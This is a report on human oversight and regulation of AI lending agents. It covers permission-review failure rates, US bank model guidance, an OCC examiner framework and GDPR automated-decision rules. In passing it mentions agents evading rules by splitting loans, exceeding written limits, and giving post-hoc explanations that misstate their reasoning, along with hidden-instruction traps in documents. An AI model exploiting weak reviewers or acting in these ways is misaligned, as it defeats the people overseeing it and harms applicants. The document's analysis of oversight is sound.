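A better test of reviewers is to plant an error. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated AI check blocked 89% of the same commands.

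The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product decision. On August 14, 2026, it began making the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, replacing manual approval of every step, which those users now have to choose. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

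Many users had already stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking. This also happens outside programming, as when a Citigroup trader clicked past a list of warnings before the bank's 2022 trading error.

The other sign of supervision is how often users interrupt the agent. Experienced users do so more often, which Anthropic interprets as evidence of active monitoring. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting suggest caution about Anthropic's interpretation. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.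 Human involvement also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

### Three hundred requests a day

Suppose a bank employee reviews 300 requests a day from lending agents, 1% of the requests are wrong, and the employee catches 60% of the wrong ones.

wrong requests per day = 300 × 0.01 = 3

caught = 3 × 0.6 = 1.8

missed = 3 × 0.4 = 1.2

Over 250 working days, 300 wrong requests get through, compared with 750 without any review. The review helps, but a customer or supervisor who hears that "a person approves every action" would probably not expect more than one failure a day. If the employee caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 650 would get through.

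Reviewing 300 requests in an eight-hour day without breaks leaves 96 seconds for each. False alarms put further pressure on the reviewer. If the reviewer also stops 2% of the 297 correct requests, that causes about six needless delays a day, compared with 1.8 errors caught. More than three out of four objections are then mistaken, and colleagues waiting for loans to go out will notice.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that human review of agents has a limit that more diligence can't overcome. Approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing only overall patterns reveals some harms too late. They propose that people do more of their work beforehand, by writing the agent's rules and specifying when it must stop and ask, and then inspect the results and revise the rules. Their argument is philosophical and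 they report no experiment. Rules written in advance could still miss an agent that splits one large loan into two.

The bank could gain by having the employee review only the requests that are hard to undo, such as payouts. Suppose these make up 30 of the 300 daily requests and errors are spread evenly across all 300. The employee would then have 16 minutes for each of the 30. If that raised the catch rate to 90%, a wrong request that is hard to undo would slip through about once every 33 working days, compared with once every eight under the old routine. The other 270 requests would go ahead unreviewed, and uncaught errors would rise from 1.2 a day to about 2.7, but the bank could still reverse nearly all of them if it found them.

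## US bank guidance on models, and its exclusion of agents

An underwriter who reads one loan file at a time can't tell whether a model's 6% probability of default is right. Checking it takes hundreds or thousands of loans, and American bank supervisors have long expected banks to have specialists test the model itself. This testing is part of model risk management, which covers how a bank tests, approves, monitors and documents its quantitative models. Regulators wrote guidance on it in 2011, long before banks had AI agents. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance with a shorter text that deliberately excludes agents.

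### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) wrote the original guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in 2011. Bankers usually call it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, which easily covers credit scores. The inputs could be entirely expert judgement, as long as the output was a number.

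The agencies were mainly concerned that a model could be wrong, or that a bank could use a sound model for something it wasn't built for, such as scoring freelancers with a model based on salaried employees. Their main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. Validators would struggle to do this if they had the wrong incentives, such as a bonus that depends on the number of loans, or too little influence to get their memos read.

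Validation, the check that a model is soundly built and that its estimates match what later happens, had three parts.

Conceptual soundness concerns a model's design. For the credit score, a validator would read the developers' reasons for choosing each variable and check that the borrowers in their data resemble the bank's own. The agencies also suggested changing the inputs slightly to see how much the output changes. If an extra $50 of monthly income cut an applicant's probability of default from 6% to 2%, the model would be unstable.

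Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank starts using the model. Staff check that the incoming data is still accurate and compare the scores with another source, such as a credit bureau. They also track overrides, which are cases where an underwriter goes against the score. If underwriters override the model often, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs rebuilding. Version B has no underwriter, so the bank has no overrides to use as evidence.

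Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what happened. One form is back-testing, which makes this comparison over a period that the developers didn't use to build the model.

### Testing the score in the loan example

Suppose the bank made 5,000 loans to applicants whom the model gave a 4% probability of defaulting within 12 months. The bank should expect about 200 defaults, but a year later it counts 300, or 6%.

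Chance could explain part of the difference. If borrowers default independently of one another, the number of defaults varies around 200 with a standard deviation of

√(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 14

About 95% of the time, the number of defaults should fall between 173 and 227, and 300 is far outside that range. With only 100 loans, the bank would expect four defaults, and six would be unremarkable. It needs roughly 370 loans to distinguish a gap of two percentage points from chance.

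Borrowers don't default independently, because a recession hits many of them at once, so the true range is wider. The validator has to look for a cause. If defaults are 50% higher than predicted in every group, at 3% instead of 2% among the safest borrowers and 12% instead of 8% among the riskiest, the model still ranks people correctly and the bank can scale up its estimates.

But suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 borrowers were freelancers, of whom 140 defaulted, and the other 4,000 were salaried, of whom 160 defaulted. The model's estimates were then exactly right for salaried borrowers, who defaulted at a rate of 4%, but much too low for freelancers, who defaulted at a rate of 14%. Raising every estimate by half would overstate the risk for salaried borrowers and still understate it for freelancers.

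The result also affects the applicant in the example. If every estimate is a third too low, a score of 6% should be 9%, and a bank that refuses anyone above 8% has been approving loans against its own policy.

Back-testing can't show the bank whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In version A, the underwriters have also turned away some applicants they distrusted, so if they have any skill, the observed 6% understates how bad the model is. The bank also has to wait a year for the results. For models with long horizons, the agencies recommended adding early-warning measures, and for a loan the bank could count missed first payments.

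### Why an agent has no equally simple test

A back-test works because the bank can later compare the number the model produced with another number. Most of what the agent in version B does can't be checked this way. It asks for a payslip, reads an account and sends a contract, and each can be right or wrong in its own way.

Repayment is a poor measure of whether the agent did its work correctly. A borrower may repay a loan that the agent approved after misreading the file, or default on one that the agent handled correctly. The default rate across the agent's loans mostly reflects the score and the cut-off, so it would look healthy even if the agent had been reading the statements of customers who never applied.

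There are also too many possible sequences to test. An agent that chooses among four options at each of ten points can take 4¹⁰, or about a million, routes through an application. Most of these routes will never occur, but a test on 1,000 old applications covers at most 0.1% of them. Testers may not think to include a case where the agent splits one large loan into two.

Even a large test can miss rare errors. Suppose the bank runs the agent on 5,000 simulated applications and it never pays the wrong account. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, the usual 95% upper limit when a test finds no failures. At 200 loans an hour, that rate would mean a wrong payment roughly every eight hours.

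Test results also go out of date. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion article, points out that suppliers update the most advanced models continuously. A test run in March may not apply to the system the bank is using in June.

Banks can still test agents by replaying files with known answers, measuring how often each step succeeds, and planting traps such as a payslip containing hidden instructions. But these tests produce separate findings, with no obvious way to combine them into one comparison like 4% predicted and 6% observed.

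### The replacement

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve calls the new text SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) counts a method as a model only if it is complex and draws on statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates from data. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules.

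This definition still covers the credit score in the loan example, but not a script that approves everyone with a score below 8%, even though the script makes the decision.

The law firm Orrick compared the two texts in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The main changes for a lender are these:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with over $30 billion in assets |
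| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its importance |
| Who validates | Generally people with no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Overrides by staff | Bank should track and analyse them | No detailed discussion |

A bank below the $30 billion line may still find the guidance relevant if it relies on many complex models.

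Even large banks don't have to follow the guidance. The agencies wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's letter to banks, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The word "alone" fits a footnote in the guidance, where the agencies keep the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. So an examiner shouldn't criticise a bank merely for skipping a back-test, but if the bank lent for years using a model that understated defaults by a third, the examiner could treat that as an unsafe practice.

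The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on safety, soundness and compliance. These models, the kind in version A, now fall under the general guidance, which has no section on them.

### What the agencies wrote about agents

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI in a footnote to the definition of a model. They wrote that these models "are novel and rapidly evolving" and that, for this reason, "they are not within the scope of this guidance". This reason concerns the pace of change and has no bearing on whether agents are risky.

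According to the footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system that the guidance doesn't cover. The principles still apply to traditional statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so they cover a credit-scoring model built with machine learning.

In version B, therefore, the guidance covers the score at step 3 but not the agent that carries out the process. However, the agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk. If an agent calculates the applicant's income and passes it to the scoring model, whoever validates the model has to check whether that income is right. An examiner could review some of the agent's work this way, but not its handling of the contract or the payout.

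An agent would probably have fallen outside the 2011 definition as well, since a payment is not an estimate. But under the 2011 guidance, qualitative approaches outside the definition "should also be subject to a rigorous control process", while the 2026 footnote leaves the bank to decide how rigorous its controls should be.

In the April bulletin, the OCC also said that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including agents. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. On July 9, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned. The same three agencies and two others had already asked for views on AI governance and controls in 2021 (CFPB, *Agencies seek wide range of views*). Meanwhile, the OCC (2026)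 has given its examiners a framework that grades agents by consequence and delegated authority.

### How much the exclusion changes

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, accepts that the 2011 framework, SR 11-7, didn't suit large language models, but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. The article argues that under SR 11-7 each model had a named owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. In a chain of agents, each agent's output becomes the next one's input, and there may be nobody responsible for the final error.

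According to the article, suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. In the earlier example, where a change in the format of bank statements cost the bank $6 million in six hours, a supplier that charged $500,000 a year would owe at most $500,000.

In *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act governs how agencies submit rules to Congress, so the decision didn't settle whether banks had to comply with the guidance. The article therefore overstates the decision's significance when it concludes that the guidance carried full supervisory force regardless of its label.

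Banks mostly wanted more freedom. In a formal comment in October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, asked the government to clarify how model guidance applied to AI and to weigh the need for controls against AI's benefits (CBA 2025). The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance, saying it made room for responsible innovation. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, said in July 2026 that banks should decide their own best uses of new technology (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Bowman*).

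*Regulatory silence* makes the best argument for this freedom. A bank can't fully validate in advance a system whose behaviour keeps changing, and delaying defensive AI may leave the bank less safe because attackers don't wait for validation. The article also warns banks not to treat the exclusion as a reprieve.

That reasoning is much stronger for security software than for lending, where an application can usually wait a day for an underwriter. The 2011 guidance was also more flexible than this argument implies, because it let a bank use a model with compensating controls when the bank couldn't finish validating it first. According to Orrick, however, industry feedback and the OCC's comments suggested that the guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than the agencies intended, especially for community banks.

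A third view is that the exclusion matters little, because banks must still operate safely and examiners can still ask how they do it. By June 2026, regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

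State regulators have gone further. Their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them far below the $30 billion threshold.

General duties depend on examiners' willingness to enforce them, and federal regulators have recently raised the threshold for criticising banks. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants them to reverse those policies, which could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Federal agencies have spent the year excluding agents from their guidance, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. A group of state attorneys general has asked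 Congress to move in the opposite direction.

The exclusion probably matters more in practice than in law. The guidance sets no enforceable standard even for credit scores, so excluding agents does not free banks from an obligation, but it does leave them without useful advice. For a credit score, a bank and its examiner both know what a back-test is and what a bad result looks like. For an agent, the bank has to devise its own test, and without a shared standard the examiner may struggle to show that the test was inadequate until the bank has lost money.

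### Duties that apply to both versions

None of this changed a lender's duties to applicants it turns down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The reasons must also be the ones the lender relied on.

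If a lender refuses credit based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used. The ban on discrimination by race, sex, age and other protected characteristics also applies whether a human underwriter or an AI agent makes the decision.

These duties are the same in versions A and B, but the bank has to meet them differently. In version A, the underwriter can write down why the loan was refused, including any reason unrelated to the score. In version B, the bank has to work out the reason from what the agent did. Asking the agent afterwards is risky, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match what drove the decision. A safer design would have the agent apply stated criteria, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, and record at step 4 which criterion the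 applicant failed.

If a payslip never arrives, the agent can't abandon the incomplete file. The bank must either decide on the application or tell the applicant what is missing and set a reasonable deadline for supplying it.

A refusal notice can also expose the agent's mistakes. If the agent overlooks a year of freelance income and the notice gives "insufficient income" as the reason, the applicant knows what to dispute. Applicants get no such notice when the agent counts the same income twice and approves a loan they can't afford.

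## The US examiner framework that grades agents by consequence and delegated authority

On November 4, 2026, the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin introduces a framework for examining how banks use AI in everyday business, including lending and payments. The framework covers agents, which the OCC and other federal regulators had left out of their model guidance less than seven months earlier. Its main idea is that an agent may need tighter controls if its failure would do more damage or if the bank has given it more power to act, and that these factors matter more than how advanced the technology is.

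### What "super intelligence" covers

The OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what federal documents used to call artificial intelligence. In most writing about AI, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human. The OCC takes its term from an executive order of September 2026 and defines it as the technologies that a federal statute already called AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

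The statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. A model that predicts whether a borrower will default fits that description, so even the score in version A of the loan example counts as super intelligence. The added words about promise and potential don't help an examiner decide whether a particular program counts.

In a footnote, the OCC describes the new framework as "more applicable to generative and agentic SI" because the April guidance, the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), already covers other AI models. In the loan example, the framework therefore applies mainly to the agent in version B.

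The OCC also disclosed that it prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

### A guide for examiners

The framework creates no duties for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess their own AI. Where the OCC describes what a bank might do, it writes "may" or "could". It gives firmer instructions to examiners, who should fit each examination to the importance of the AI use and to the bank's size, complexity and risk profile.

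The OCC also issued the framework without the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which had joined the OCC in April. Two banks could run the same lending agent and face different questions about it because one has a national charter and the other a state charter.

Banks still have a practical reason to read the framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework gives banks insight into what examiners may consider. A bank that knows the likely questions will probably prepare answers, whether or not anyone can require them. But the questions may change, since the OCC plans to update the framework regularly.

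### No separate risk category

The OCC wrote sixteen components about AI, a method for sorting AI uses into tiers, and a glossary, but told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. This instruction is consistent with the AI-specific material because the OCC separates what an examiner asks about an agent from where the bank records the answer.

Suppose the agent in version B misreads bank statements. If it approves a borrower who can't afford the loan, the bank has a credit risk. If it takes the wrong account number and pays a stranger, the bank has an operational risk. If it refuses a good applicant and gives a false reason, the bank has a compliance risk. The OCC wants the bank to manage each risk under its existing category, and wants examiners to ask how the agent contributes to all three. The OCC calls the routes from one fault to several kinds of loss "transmission channels".

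This avoids some of the duplication that a separate rulebook would bring. But the OCC says banks needn't add up their AI risk across categories, even though a total can reveal something the separate entries don't.

For example, suppose a bank has three agents, for lending, payments and debt collection. Each has a 2% chance per year of a failure that costs $2 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three in the same year is

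0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008, or 1 in 125,000

But if all three agents run on the same supplier's AI model, and the likely cause of failure is a bad update to that model, they will fail together. The chance of losing $6 million in a year is then 2%. In both cases, the expected loss is $120,000 a year and the three entries in the bank's records look the same.

The framework gives examiners a way to find this problem. In Morrison Foerster's summary, the factors for classifying a use include interdependencies, and the things a bank may report internally include concentrations. An examiner who asks which agents share a supplier will find the problem, but nothing requires the bank to identify it beforehand.

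The OCC takes a similar position on risk appetite, the amount of risk a bank's board is willing to accept. A board may set a risk appetite for AI if it finds that useful, but examiners shouldn't require one.

### How a use gets its grade

According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may assess each use of AI before deployment and again when something material changes. The table applies the suggested factors to the two versions of the loan.

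| Factor | Version A: score and underwriter | Version B: agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of the decision | Applicant gets or doesn't get credit | The same |
| Reversibility | High: the underwriter can discard a score | Low once the bank has paid out |
| Customer and financial impact | Errors spread at an underwriter's pace | Errors spread at up to 200 loans an hour |
| Autonomy | The model stops after its estimate | Six steps with no approval |
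| Data sensitivity | Income and credit history | Also full bank statements and messages |
| Explainability | Underwriter can give reasons | Bank must reconstruct reasons from records |
| Provenance (where the system came from) | Usually one developer | Perhaps a platform, an outside AI model and the bank's own score |
| Permission scope | One set of figures | Statements, messages, contracts and payments |
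| Interdependencies | The score goes to one person | Each step depends on the one before |

The OCC condenses these into three considerations: the potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight. Transfer of agency is roughly how much power to decide and act the bank has handed to the system. Adding oversight doesn't reduce it. If a supervisor watches version B as it works, the bank has handed over as much power as before, but someone can take it back.

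Delegated authority also differs from permission scope. An agent that can only approve or reject loan applications has very few tools, but it makes the decision that matters most to the applicant. TD's mortgage agent can do far more, but it has less authority over the decision because it prepares the file for an underwriter.

The last part of the framework gives a method for sorting uses into risk tiers and defines each tier. The OCC calls the method and the definitions illustrative, so a bank can set its own tiers. However many tiers a bank uses, version B should rank above version A, because it is riskier on eight of the nine factors in the table and equal on the first. But version A isn't a low-risk use, since its score influences who gets credit.

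The bank can lower version B's risk by having an employee release each payment. This improves the agent's reversibility and narrows its permission scope, but it doesn't help applicants whom the agent wrongly refuses. If the bank lowered the whole agent's grade because of this change alone, it would overlook those applicants.

How a bank combines the nine factors also affects the result. If it scores each factor from 1 to 5, a script that only makes payments might score 5 on consequence, reversibility, impact and autonomy, and 1 on the other five. Taking the average would give the script 25 ÷ 9, or about 2.8, which is below the midpoint of the scale, while taking the highest score would give it a 5. An examiner who sees only the final tier won't know which method the bank used.

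### The simple agent and the sophisticated writer

Technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

Suppose, for example, that an advanced model drafts 200 credit memos a day and makes a serious error in 5% of them. Employees catch nine of the ten faulty memos, and each one they miss costs the bank $500 on average. A simple script, meanwhile, makes 200 payouts a day and sends 0.1% of them to the wrong account, losing $10,000 on each misdirected payout.

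drafting model: 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 × $500 = $500 a day

payment script: 200 × 0.001 × $10,000 = $2,000 a day

The script's error rate is fifty times lower, but it costs the bank four times as much because no one reviews its output before a mistake causes a loss.

But the comparison depends on how many faulty memos the employees catch. If they caught only two of the ten, the drafting model would cost $4,000 a day, twice as much as the script. A catch rate that low is plausible, because radiologists and doctors given wrong advice have often followed it. "Internal drafting" covers everything from tidying meeting minutes to writing the memo an underwriter uses to make a decision, and only the first can safely be called low-risk. The OCC wrote that the simple agent "could" present greater risk, which allows for cases where the drafting model is riskier.

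The example also covers software that only follows fixed rules, which the April guidance leaves out. It is debatable whether such a program meets the statutory definition of AI, but the OCC evidently wants examiners to think about it.

Certavixx Technologies, a technology supplier, offered a cleaner comparison in its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. The company describes one AI model used in three ways: to draft research summaries, to recommend credit decisions to an underwriter, and to make payments for a company's treasury. The technology is the same each time, so any difference in risk has to come from what the model is allowed to do. Certavixx argues that rules based on the type of technology would be too strict for the drafting and too lax for familiar software with a lot of authority. The factors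 it proposes instead include how fast a failure spreads, which the OCC's list covers only indirectly.

### Approval or monitoring

The framework lets banks choose between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Morrison Foerster reports that the choice may depend on factors such as the use's potential consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume.

A faster agent does more damage before anyone reacts, which favours requiring approval, but it also makes approving every action more expensive. If version B handles 200 loans an hour and an employee needs five minutes to check each payout, the bank needs about 17 employees checking at all times. If it checked only the riskiest tenth of payouts, it would need two.

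The bank would rely on monitoring for the rest, and the useful test there is whether the supervisor can intervene in practice. At 200 loans an hour, the agent pays out one loan every 18 seconds. If the supervisor needs two minutes to read a file and decide that something is wrong, the agent has already paid out that loan and the next six. The bank would have to hold each payment for longer than the supervisor takes to notice a problem and act on it, say for ten minutes, because a stop button alone would come too late.

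An examiner with no knowledge of AI could check this by comparing the length of the hold with the time staff take to respond to an alert.

### Permitted use

The first component of the framework concerns what the bank allows the system to do. Morrison Foerster lists what a bank may write down before deployment. For version B, the entries might look like this:

- **What the agent is for:** personal loans of up to $20,000 to existing customers.
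- **What it is not for:** business loans, or changes to existing loans.
- **Who or what may start it:** the bank's application form, and no other agent.
- **What it may access:** the applicant's own accounts, and only while the application is open.
- **What it may do:** request documents, obtain a score, decide, issue a standard contract and create a payment.
- **When a person must review or stop it:** conflicting income figures, a second application within 30 days, or a sudden change in the approval rate.

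The entry on who or what may start the agent is easy to overlook. A customer-service agent that can start the lending agent effectively has the lending agent's powers, even if its own permissions cover only answering questions.

A bank needs technical restrictions as well as written limits, because an agent can exceed a written limit. The restrictions should, for example, block the agent from opening a stranger's account. The framework covers this partly under cybersecurity, where a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, meaning the ways an attacker could get in or do harm.

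The bank may revise these documents after a material change. But suppliers update some AI models continuously, and an update could change how the agent reads payslips even though the bank itself has changed nothing. An examiner could reasonably ask who at the bank finds out about such updates and who decides whether they are material.

### Testing and monitoring

The April guidance excluded agents, but in November the OCC reintroduced some of that guidance's principles for examiners. According to Morrison Foerster, parts of model risk management may be instructive for agents, but a bank may adapt them to a system that changes often, depends on a supplier or doesn't give the same answer every time.

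That last property affects how a bank tests an agent. A conventional scoring model gives the same applicant the same score on every run, so one run is enough. If an agent mishandles a particular file 10% of the time, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. The chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is 0.9ⁿ, so the bank would need 29 runs of that file to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the error.

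The OCC places testing under "assurance", which means evidence that the controls keep working. Besides testing how well the agent reads payslips, a bank would need to test its controls by sending through a payment that should be held and checking whether the hold works.

According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the framework's monitoring component covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An agent may handle 99.9% of applications correctly, but that average doesn't show whether the remaining errors are misspelled names or payments to criminals.

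### Suspension and recovery

For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system, continue operating without it and repair the damage. Suspending an agent is easier than deciding who will do its work afterwards.

Suppose the bank in version B has kept ten underwriters, each of whom can handle two loans an hour. The agent was handling 200 an hour. In an eight-hour day, the underwriters can process 160 of the 1,600 applications, leaving a backlog of 1,440. After five days, 7,200 people are waiting, and the bank's legal deadline for answering them still applies. Managers will be under pressure to switch the agent back on before anyone knows what went wrong.

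Some applications will also be half finished. The bank may have signed contracts it hasn't paid out, which it must honour unless it has grounds to withdraw. Staff can handle these cases only if the agent recorded how far it got with each one. A realistic test of the off switch would stop the agent in the middle of a working day and have employees finish a sample of its files.

The component also covers outside agents that reach the bank through the bank's channels. An applicant might use a personal AI agent to fill in the loan form, send documents and accept the contract. The bank can't test that agent in advance or limit what it does elsewhere, but it can control what its channels accept, for instance by requiring the applicant to confirm the contract in person or through the bank's app.

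### What examiners can do about a poor answer

An examiner who finds that a bank has no written limits for its lending agent can't cite the bank for breaching the framework. The examiner would need to point to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that both agencies recently adopted standards that focus examiners on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation. Much of what the OCC describes in the framework is process and documentation, such as inventories, named owners, records of permitted use and tested recovery plans. An examiner who finds these missing may therefore have little basis for criticizing the bank until their absence leads to a substantial loss.

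A loss must also be large to count as "material" at a large bank. In an earlier example, an agent that misread every bank statement for six hours cost its bank $6 million, which is 0.02% of assets for a bank with $30 billion. A few hundred wrongful refusals would cost the bank even less, though they could matter a great deal to the applicants. Their protection has to come from lending and discrimination law, which the framework leaves unchanged.

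Some of the criticism of the April guidance by American Banker's contributors also applies to the OCC's framework. One article asked whether a bank could name the individual, rather than the committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first". The OCC has since given examiners a reason to ask nearly the same question, because the framework's governance component includes accountable executives, an owner for each use and a complete inventory. But a bank that can't answer still hasn't broken a rule.

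The framework is closer to the approach of Harker, who had favoured relying on examiners' existing tools. It gives examiners better questions to ask without changing their powers. Banks had lobbied for clarity and fewer prescriptive controls, so this is close to a good outcome for them, although the OCC doesn't expect them to use the document that provides the clarity.

### State examiners and attorneys general

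State supervisors had moved first. The playbook that Pape describes came out in mid-September 2026, seven weeks before the OCC's framework.

Both publications are written for examiners, sort AI uses by risk, and are optional. The document requests in the state playbook could make a practical difference, especially at small banks. An examiner who requests the last three months of rejected payments gets evidence of how a bank oversees its agent, rather than just the confident description that a general question may produce.

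The state agencies supervise 79% of American banks, but that figure ignores bank size. The OCC supervises the main banking subsidiaries of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo, so its framework covers a far larger share of lending than of banks. A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. The bank could therefore face detailed questions about its lending agent from a state examiner and much more general ones from a federal examiner.

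Neither set of tiers requires a bank to do anything. The state attorneys general who appealed to Congress in September wanted stronger rules. Only legislation or a formal regulation could require every bank to follow a suggestion such as having a tested way to suspend a lending agent.

State attorneys general have their own reasons to want this framework. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general can sue a national bank to enforce state law but can't inspect it as a supervisor would. If a national bank's AI agent wrongly refused thousands of applicants, a state could sue once the harm came to light, but it couldn't send an examiner beforehand to ask who could stop the agent.

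## Data protection law and the test of a solely automated decision

European data protection law gives rights to an applicant whom a lending agent wrongly refuses, which the OCC's framework does not. People can enforce their rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and a company that breaches them risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One of these rights, in Article 22, depends on whether a person took part in a decision, so it comes close to separating version A of the loan from version B, although lawmakers wrote it years before banks had AI agents.

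### The elements of Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right applies only if no human plays a real part in the decision.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

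Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person such as their economic situation or reliability. Estimating a customer's probability of default is profiling in this sense. Article 22 doesn't forbid profiling, so a bank with a legal basis for the processing may score its customers as long as the scores don't lead to automated decisions with serious effects.

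A loan contract has legal effects because it creates rights and debts. A refusal creates neither, but it can still affect the applicant in a similarly significant way. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), lists the signs of a significant effect. The decision could seriously affect someone's circumstances or choices, have long-lasting effects, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. The guide's counterexample is an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries that match their interests. Article 22 doesn't apply to this agent, even though it works without supervision, because the summaries don't have a significant effect on employees.

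A company may still make a solely automated decision if the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

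Banks would most like to rely on the contract exception, but it requires the automated decision to be "necessary" for the contract, which is a strict test. A bank that made $20,000 loans with underwriters for decades can't easily argue that it now needs an agent to decide on them. In guidelines that EU authorities still use, a group of national regulators accepted that a very large number of applications can make routine human involvement impractical, but they expected the company to consider less intrusive methods first. Consent is also hard to rely on because it must be freely given, and an applicant with no other way to get the loan has little choice.

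Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or trade union membership. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and safeguards are required in either case. This matters more for version B, where the agent reads whole bank statements, than for version A, where the scoring model receives only a few figures. Bank statements may show union dues, payments to a clinic or gifts to a church. The bank would have to stop the agent from taking these into account and would need records to prove it had done so.

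### When a person's involvement counts

A company can't avoid Article 22 by having staff routinely apply a computer's result without influencing it, because the decision is still solely automated. The same regulators' guidelines require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

It also matters when a person is involved in the process. *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the rule that Britain inherited from the EU. A process may be solely automated even if a person typed in the data, but not if someone "weighs up and interprets the result" before applying it to the individual. An employee who copies an applicant's income into a form therefore does not stop the bank's decision from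 being solely automated, but one who considers whether the 6% fits the rest of the file may.

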